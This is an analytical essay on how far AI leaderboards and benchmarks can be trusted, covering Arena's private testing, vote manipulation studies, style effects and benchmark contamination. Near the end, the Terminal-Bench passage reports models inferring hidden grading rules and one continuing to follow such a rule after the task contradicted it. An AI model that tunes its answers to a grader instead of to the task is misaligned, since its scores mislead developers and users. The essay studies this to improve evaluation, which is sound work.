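The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for the simulated gain, neither of which measures what happened on Arena. A summary box gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These can't both describe the same simulation, since testing more variants should not produce a smaller gain. The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version, which Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes as showing 100 points from 20 variants. The study later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning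 conference, but the conference abstract gives no figure for the gain, and neither does the text of Singh and colleagues' slides.

Arena objected mainly that the original simulation contained no battles. Singh and colleagues drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and a spread they chose themselves, and the size of the gain depended entirely on that spread. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real battle data. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the gain was about 11 points.

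In their revision, Singh and colleagues simulated individual battles and estimated the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does. This answered part of the objection, but the result still depends on how much the simulated variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, considerably more than in the worked example above.

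The two sides also measured different things. Arena's 11 points come entirely from luck, because its simulated models were identical. (The worked example has the same amount of luck only by coincidence, since it assumes fewer variants and larger errors.) The 50 points also include real differences between variants, which *Feedback on Figure 7* treats as harmless on the grounds that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

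Arena also argued that a boost from luck fades as new people vote on the released model. This is correct, but the boost fades more slowly if votes from the private test remain in the calculation. With 3,000 of those votes and 2,000 new ones, a lucky 11 points would shrink to about 7. Arena called the effect minimal, but 11 points was also the gap between fifth and thirteenth place on the November 2026 list.

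Real differences between variants, meaning that Arena's voters reliably prefer one to another, probably matter more than luck. If voters prefer a variant because its answers are more accurate, other users benefit too. But they may prefer it for its tone or formatting, in which case the developer has gained rank without making the model more useful. This can happen even if nobody at the company meant to chase the ranking, as long as they choose the variant that scores highest. The Decoder quotes Arena's more favorable view, that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

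### Entering the same model twice

Cohere also tried multiple submissions on Arena itself. In March 2025 it entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open-weight model that interprets images, without telling Arena they were the same model. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical models was within the expected noise because their error bars overlapped. It also complained that Singh and colleagues had left out the error bars, although Arena had shared them. The revised paper includes them, at roughly 20 points either way for each copy, which makes the gap unremarkable. But noise of that size supports Singh and colleagues' point that a developer could gain places by entering a model twice and keeping the higher score, even if Arena's rank spreads counted the two copies as tied.

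The second experiment used two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the error bars are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. The simulated gains depend on how much variants usually differ, and a single pair is not enough to estimate that.

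### Who gets the battles

Developers get votes from Arena battles, and they can also see what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit labs.

They also divided the models by licence. The table adds averages per model and counts every model outside the two open categories as proprietary, which is an assumption.

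| Type of model | Number of models | Share of data | Average share per model | Removed or inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% | 80% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% | 87.8% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% | 89% |

Arena objected that the study had put open models at 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics put them at 40.9%. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models and left out open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma. In the study's revised version, the two categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. A proprietary model still received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one on average, but this gap is much smaller than the original 8.8% suggested.

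Part of the difference in how much data developers receive comes from how often Arena shows their models. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That policy is sensible for a website, but it also gives developers of highly ranked models more data.

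How much Arena data a developer receives also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that runs its own API receives every prompt that Arena sends to its model. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public datasets or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving the model. This puts developers that release weights and leave the hosting to others at a disadvantage, but not open-weight developers that sell hosted access, as long as Arena uses their service. Testing private variants brings a developer still more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

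### Does the data help?

Old Arena prompts help predict new ones because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of about 20% of each month's prompts. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word.

To find out how much a developer could gain from this, they trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies received the same amount of training and differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, math, code and multilingual data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer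 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the model had improved on Arena but not in general. They consider the estimate conservative because they did not try to find the best mixture and because large companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data.

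Arena replied that ArenaHard is a static benchmark scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the 112% figure can't show what would happen on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues defend their choice of ArenaHard by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's and that Arena itself published the test.

That correlation is weaker support than it looks because it comes from comparing models that many developers trained in different ways, and better models tend to do well on both lists. A model trained specifically on Arena prompts might gain more on ArenaHard than it would with human voters. The experiment shows fairly clearly that training on Arena data raises GPT-4o's ratings of a model's answers to Arena prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the model's Arena score would rise.

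The evidence for overfitting is also incomplete. MMLU tests factual knowledge, which practice in conversation should not improve much. The experiment had no comparison group trained on ordinary conversations from another source, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned Arena's peculiarities or became better at answering open-ended requests, a skill that would be useful elsewhere.

### Removed models

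Arena regularly stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost disappeared from battles, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Arena's rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer versions existed "and/or" more than three developers offered better models at the same price or less. Outsiders could not easily check which condition had applied.

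Arena removed open models somewhat more often than proprietary ones. Singh and colleagues state that 64% of the silently removed models were open, but the removal rates they report imply a share closer to 53%. Some of the difference in removal rates between open and proprietary models may come from quality, since a rule that retires outclassed models will remove more from the weaker group.

Removing models from the leaderboard can distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model uses two models' battles with others to estimate how the two compare, which works only if conditions stay similar. Conditions on Arena have changed; for instance, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and gradually shifted the battles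 from one kind to the other. When they removed one model halfway through, the final order of the four changed. In another simulation, with seven models, the ranking was wrong when too few pairs had battled each other.

These simulations show that removing models could distort a ranking, but not whether Arena's ranking was wrong or by how much. Arena accepted the complaint about transparency and promised to mark retired models clearly.

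### Luck without private testing

A leading score can be too high even if every developer enters just one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) studied this "winner's curse" on 14 static benchmarks, which did not include Arena. A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and the model in first place has usually been lucky in which tasks were sampled. When many competitors are close, picking the top model on a public leaderboard is itself a kind of best-of-N selection.

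Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries again, and compared the new winner's score on the drawn tasks with its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times. The average excess, scaled down to allow for the smaller samples, is an estimate of how much luck adds to the top score.

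The two tied leaders had solved 79.2% of the tasks, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. Each came first in at most 31% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test could not determine. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and 12 of the benchmarks had more than one model in the leading group.

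A test of the correction method used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to rescore it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points estimated to come from luck. An increase this small is weak evidence of a better model. The seven records aren't false for that reason, though, because the scores they replaced were probably inflated too.

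The inflation comes from the limited number of tasks, so keeping the questions secret would not fix it. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues also assume a fixed set of known entries, so their correction can't account for variants that a developer tested but never submitted. On a public benchmark, a developer can test any number of variants on its own computers without an organization such as Arena knowing.

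If a model ranks first on a benchmark and then does slightly worse on new questions, chance may fully explain the drop, whatever its developer's revenue model. This effect, called the winner's curse, is the baseline for comparisons between developers.

### Arena's current rules

Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, but not the two that most directly concern private testing. The table compares their recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

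| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares private results only with the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, within the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
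| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can't withdraw a public model in the same way. Once testing begins, Arena completes it and publishes the score.

The policy does limit the role of luck. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies however many models a developer tested, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

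Developers that want a score before a model's official release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. This addresses a problem with Llama 4, where Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customized version (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Arena now promises to release less data than it promised just after the audit. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed it to releasing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce the ranking. The current policy refers to releasing "a fraction of the data". Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models, so developers can still use private testing to get training material as well as to choose a variant.

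### Arena's customers

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and its annualized revenue rose from $30 million to $100 million in the first half of 2026. Constantin notes that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, so it could fall quickly if a few large customers left.

LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round, and the other investors included Andreessen Horowitz and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell.

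The Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes the October announcement, in which Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use. Arena's position resembles that of a credit-rating agency, which is paid by the companies whose debt it rates. Arena depends on developers for revenue and early access to their models, and a strict limit on private variants would restrict something they value. But its ratings would be worth little to anyone if buyers stopped trusting them.

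None of the evidence here shows that a customer has bought a better score. The audit can't show whether any has, because its data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. For the same reason, payments for that service can't explain the unequal access that Singh and colleagues found.

### What the audit implies about revenue models

Singh and colleagues found that large proprietary developers had an advantage on most measures, with models that appeared in more battles and stayed on the site longer. But this is mainly evidence about Arena's choices. Arena shows strong models more often, and most of the strongest were proprietary, so their developers would have received more data even if they had not cared about rank.

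Private testing is better evidence of what developers want, because they decide whether to do it. Developers of both open-weight and proprietary models tested privately. Meta, which tested the most variants (27), was preparing to release open weights. Only one of Google's ten variants belonged to its open-weight Gemma family, and most were versions of the proprietary Gemini. The prospect of outside checks did not discourage Meta from testing heavily, though it may discourage other open-weight developers from pursuing rank.

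The pattern is clearer when the companies are grouped by source of funding. Meta, Google and Amazon ran the most private tests, and all three can pay for AI development out of other businesses. OpenAI, which depends on selling access, ran about three to five by Arena's count. This is roughly what the simple model in the previous section predicts if a high rank is equally valuable to every company.

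The pattern is fragile, however. Academic labs have even less sales income at stake, yet they ran no private tests. Having enough staff and computing power to produce many variants may explain the counts just as well as revenue does. The counts also cover only three months, which included the preparations for Llama 4. Singh and colleagues think they may have undercounted private tests by companies with fewer releases in that period.

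The number of variants a company tests is also an uncertain measure of how much effort it puts solely into ranking. Meta has a legitimate reason to test which version of its public assistant people like best. A company that tests three variants might choose among them purely by Arena score, while one that tests 27 might give more weight to accuracy or cost. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need the rejected variants' results on other tests and their Arena scores, which Arena has but doesn't publish.

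## Experiments on votes and answer style

Singh and colleagues examined how developers had used Arena's rules. Other researchers have used Arena's published votes to simulate what a dishonest voter or developer could achieve and to work out what honest voters reward. Both kinds of research help show how far a model's rank can rise without the model becoming more useful.

### How far manipulation can move a model

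Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, recalculated the Arena ranking offline from a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, after adding manipulated votes, prompts or models.

| Simulated manipulation | Limit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, choosing the most helpful vote each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Dishonest votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
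| Adding copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Honest votes on prompts that suit the model | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | Both limits | 45 places |

The 45-place gain involved no dishonest votes. Only nine models gained more than ten places from that combination, compared with 23 from dishonest voting. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total.

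Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in it. On Arena's text ranking in November 2026, 2% of the total would be about 185,000 votes, which would be hard to cast unnoticed. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the simulated one and therefore easier to manipulate.

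### Why votes between two models can move a third

In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it. Fleisig and colleagues build on earlier work showing that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly does the same thing, because it orders AI models by their average win rate against all opponents. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how its rivals do against everyone else.

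Suppose three models, A, B and C, meet 100 times in each pairing:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 48 | 70 | 118 |
| B | 52 | – | 72 | 124 |
| C | 30 | 28 | – | 58 |

When every pair of models has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins, so B is first. If dishonest voters turn ten of B's wins over C into wins for C, B's total drops to 114 and A moves into first place. This happens even though B still beats A by 52 to 48 and no vote involving A has changed.

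Adding models can have the same effect. If A beats a weak model, D, in 80 of 100 battles and B beats it in 60, each copy of D adds 20 more wins to A's total than to B's.

The gains from copies may be smaller in practice than in the simulation. Fleisig and colleagues made each copy by duplicating an existing model's battles, including any lucky results, but a real copy would collect its own votes. Arena's current policy also restricts the leaderboard to "first-party" models, which should stop a developer from entering copies of a rival's model, but not copies of its own.

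Luck may have inflated the results for chosen prompts too. The simulation duplicated battles in whichever language suited the model best, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. Reka Core, for instance, rose from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts. Models whose best language had fewer battles gained more, as expected if some of these strengths were due to chance. But luck is unlikely to explain all the gains, because sorting prompts by broader traits, such as creativity and math, still produced gains of up to 14 places.

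### Earlier work on votes and copies

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that an attacker could alter Arena's ranking with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no bot protection or other defenses. Their simulated attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer with more than 95% accuracy.

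Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested manipulation on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Any one model appears in only about 1% of battles, so an attacker who waits for it wastes most of their effort. With 20,000 new votes, waiting raised a model by about four places on average, while using every battle raised it by about ten. The ten-place gain is for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess, the average gain was three to five places.

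Huang and colleagues count only votes in battles that the attacker believes include the favored model, while Min and colleagues count all votes, so the thousand and the 20,000 aren't directly comparable.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* studies how much a developer gains by entering identical copies of its own model, as Cohere did in its test. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, one extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The benefit was larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding. The copies are all public, unlike models in private testing, so requiring developers to publish every score wouldn't remove the advantage.

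The study's remedy is to make developers rank their own models in advance. If a model scores higher than one its developer placed above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match that model's. Submitting a second copy of a model then gives no extra chance of a high place, because the developer has to choose between the copies before seeing any votes.

A company with both proprietary and open-weight models might still have a reason to misreport how it ranks them. If it ranked its proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model could lower the open-weight model's score and make it lose first place among open models. Applying the correction separately within each list solves this problem.

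### Defenses and evidence of real attacks

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. They suggest countering chosen prompts by giving each group of prompts equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions can't dominate. They also suggest countering dishonest votes with verified accounts, checks for people whose votes always help the same model, and limits on viewing battles without voting.

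Min and colleagues found that simple checks work against basic attacks on the votes. Suspending users who kept making the same choice removed 80% of the gain from one attack. Discarding votes that contradicted past results between the same two models worked less well, and the more effective attacks still raised a model by at least six places.

Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and a system for detecting malicious users when it began working with Huang and colleagues. It then started adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Huang and colleagues concluded that the defenses make an attack substantially more expensive. The simulations by Fleisig and colleagues don't include these defenses, so their results show how sensitive the scoring method is better than they predict what would happen on the live site.

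None of these studies shows that a developer has manipulated votes. People who bet on the rankings also have a motive to do so. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a bet on which company would top Arena on 31 March 2025, with 2,210 traders and a volume of $936,000. One bettor claimed online to have profited by casting automated votes. Arena replied that it had protections against this, but it is unclear from the exchange whether any of the votes counted.

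Close rankings are fragile even without an attack. The Decoder reports a study in which removing 0.003% of the ratings, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top-ranked model on a popular platform.

### What voters reward

Honest voters can also raise a model's rank for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Arena's main response is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in 2024. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

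P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms are the differences between their answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give to that feature. The fitting procedure estimates all of these at once. Arena then ranks models by β alone, which is an estimate of how they would do if their answers had the same style.

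The method divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect and that formatting had a smaller one. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate study that uses the same method, the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. The study's two rounds of voting gave length weights of 0.17 and 0.39, compared with Arena's published 0.25, so the strength of the preference for longer answers seems to vary with the voters or the task.

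In a later analysis of tone, Arena had an AI model sort answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These are raw win rates, so very positive answers may have won partly because the more cheerful models were also better.

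The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes, using only the text voters could see when they voted. They measured vocabulary, sentence structure, length and formatting. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the other variables, including which model wrote the answer. In an otherwise even contest, that is a win rate of about 52.6%, or about 18 points on Arena's scale. More varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, and greater length with 8%.

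Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning after a single prompt but only 3% higher odds after two or more, while the figure for vocabulary hardly changed. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may have different tasks or habits.

Factors unrelated to the answers can also influence votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases when it began counting the votes in May. Without the correction, companies whose models people already used most would have had an advantage.

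### Do voters prefer correct answers?

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested whether judges favor well-presented answers even when those answers contain factual errors. They wrote deliberately flawed answers with the help of an AI model and asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This shows that style can outweigh accuracy, but not how often it does on Arena, where few answers have errors planted in them.

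Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human-labeled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable. The figure is also hard to interpret. Someone choosing between two answers at random would disagree with about half of the votes, so 52%, taken literally, would mean that votes contain almost no information about quality.

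Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French Compar:IA ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmark results. The correlation was 0.72 for the 38 models on both lists, which suggests that voters tended to prefer more capable models.

Adjusting the ranking for style didn't improve the match. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language too. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with each of the six other benchmarks checked, although all these differences could be due to chance. One explanation is that better models also organize their answers better, so adjusting for style removes some of the evidence of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Researchers would have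 to show voters the same content in different styles to separate the effects of style and content.

AI judges aren't an obvious substitute for voters. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of model quality. This is another reason to be cautious about the ArenaHard training experiment, in which the judge was an AI model.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents using what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or asking the model to try again. A download is better evidence than a vote that the user wanted the result, but it doesn't show that the result was correct.

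### Differences between developers

Vote manipulation doesn't clearly favor either open-weight or proprietary developers. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision and proprietary ones with only about 40–50%, which might make open-weight models easier to promote with dishonest votes. But they used different methods for the two groups. Min and colleagues used a single method for both and recognized OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o-mini about as reliably as two open-weight models.

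In the French data, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places after the full style-control adjustment. The table lists the largest changes that Zilinskas and colleagues report.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | Down 48 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Mistral | Open | Down 35 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Mistral | Open | Down 33 |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Open | Down 29 |
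| o4-mini | OpenAI | Proprietary | Up 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Proprietary | Up 28 |
| Trinity Large Preview | Arcee AI | Open | Up 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Anthropic | Proprietary | Up 34 |
| GPT-5.3 | OpenAI | Proprietary | Up 43 |

All four of the models that fell furthest have open weights, and four of the five that rose furthest are proprietary. This pattern is consistent with open-weight developers relying more on presentation to win votes. But these are nine extreme cases out of 116, and heavy formatting may be an unintended result of training rather than an attempt to raise rankings. Mistral's proprietary Medium 2508 also fell, from 2nd to 15th, when the researchers adjusted for formatting alone.

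Revenue explains the pattern even less well, since the model that fell furthest and the one that rose furthest are both OpenAI's. Arena's results are similarly mixed. When it introduced style control in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose. The later adjustment for tone lowered xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's customized version of Llama 4, and raised Claude 3.7. In Arena's ranking of models that interpret images, *VisionArena* (2024) found large falls for Reka Flash and the open-weight InternVL.

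Anthropic's models rose in all three comparisons that mention them, which would fit a company that depends on paying customers and has less reason to appeal to casual voters. But OpenAI has a similar revenue model, and its results are mixed. Zilinskas and colleagues didn't compare models by license or source of funding, but they have published the measurements needed to do so.

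## Tests on unseen questions and real work

If a developer has tuned a model to a benchmark's questions, the model should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Outsiders can check this without knowing how the developer trained the model. The method dates to 2024, when Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new school math problems that imitates the popular public benchmark GSM8K. They looked for models that scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. To find out whether open-weight developers overfit more than proprietary ones, researchers have to compare how much accuracy drops in each group.

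### The excess drop

Suppose open-weight models average 70% on a public benchmark and 55% on new questions, while proprietary models average 75% and 68%. The open-weight models drop 15 points and the proprietary models drop 7, so the open-weight models have an excess drop of 8 points.

The 15-point drop alone doesn't prove that developers optimized for the benchmark. The new questions may simply be harder, which would lower every model's score, including those of models whose developers never looked at the benchmark. Models that led the old ranking also tend to score lower on a new test because their high scores were partly luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Subtracting the proprietary models' drop removes whatever affects both groups equally.

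Some bias can remain, because a harder test doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points. Suppose the new questions cut every model's odds of a correct answer to a third of what they were. A model that scored 90% has its odds cut from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is a score of 75%. A model that scored 70% falls to about 44%. The weaker model loses 11 points more than the stronger one, although neither has overfitted. In the example with 70% and 75%, correcting for this only reduces the excess drop from 8 points to about 7, because the two groups start close together. The correction matters much more when the groups are far apart, as open-weight and proprietary models often are.

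### Refreshed coding tests

Coding has the most new tests, partly because its best-known benchmark has become less reliable. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public GitHub projects, so the problems and their solutions are online. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro includes code from private commercial projects, according to *SWE-Bench++* (2025).

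Other tests keep adding recent problems. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced one that continuously collects new bugs from real projects. On another, SWE-rebench, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8%, about 12 points below the 56.2% that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had measured on SWE-bench Verified. Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 57.6% on SWE-rebench in December 2025, slightly ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The two models ranked in the same order in Google's own SWE-bench Verified results. These figures can't be used to calculate an excess drop, because the testers used different setups and possibly problems from different months.

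DeepSWE takes a third approach. Its 113 tasks were written from scratch, based on 91 open-source projects, and the solutions were never submitted to those projects. The research institute Epoch AI notes that this limits contamination. Open-weight and proprietary models score almost the same on this test. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 73.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2%.

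But DeepSWE is now a well-known target too. MaxxBench, released in October 2026, alters 89 of DeepSWE's tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues ran two models on both versions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). Scores fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This is close to an ideal pair of tests, since each altered task can be compared with its original. But Qin and colleagues ran no proprietary model, so harder tasks could explain some or all of the drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points. If GPT-6 Astra also fell by 13 points, it and DeepSeek would still be nearly tied.

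Qin and colleagues have more direct evidence of overfitting from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents using partly hidden grading rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. The instructions mention no ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four when the researchers asked what its instructions were. Any harmony textbook gives vocal ranges, so the model could have guessed them. But an automated judge found hidden rules in the model's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers asked for the instructions directly, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

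Schaeffer and Räuker, whose experiment Qin and colleagues were repeating, found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the task had changed to contradict it. A more capable model might also be better at guessing what a grader wants, but that doesn't easily explain this result. A difference in revenue model is an unlikely cause, because both Kimi versions come from one company and appeared within four months of each other.

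### Test questions in the training data

Qin and colleagues also checked four open-weight base models for benchmark questions. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote other questions from the same benchmark that weren't in the prompt, along with the correct answers. Baidu's model reproduced four programming problems in a row, including the misspelling "examble".

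The table shows how much of two benchmarks each model reproduced exactly. The last two columns give each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, first as normally scored and then with every reproduced question marked wrong.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (math) | Average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
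| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves Baidu's model from first place to last. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. A low figure doesn't prove that the training data were clean, because a model can learn from a question without being able to reproduce it.

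These results don't follow a simple pattern by openness or source of revenue. All four models have open weights, yet the share of HumanEval they reproduced ranges from 7% to 96%. Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu all have large businesses outside AI (games, phones and search advertising), and both the least and the most affected models come from this group. The experiment also needs base models, which proprietary developers rarely release, so one of them could have the same problem without outsiders being able to show it this way.

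### Secret questions

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent such leaks, but readers then have to trust whoever runs the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between secrecy and transparency. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published the fullest comparisons.

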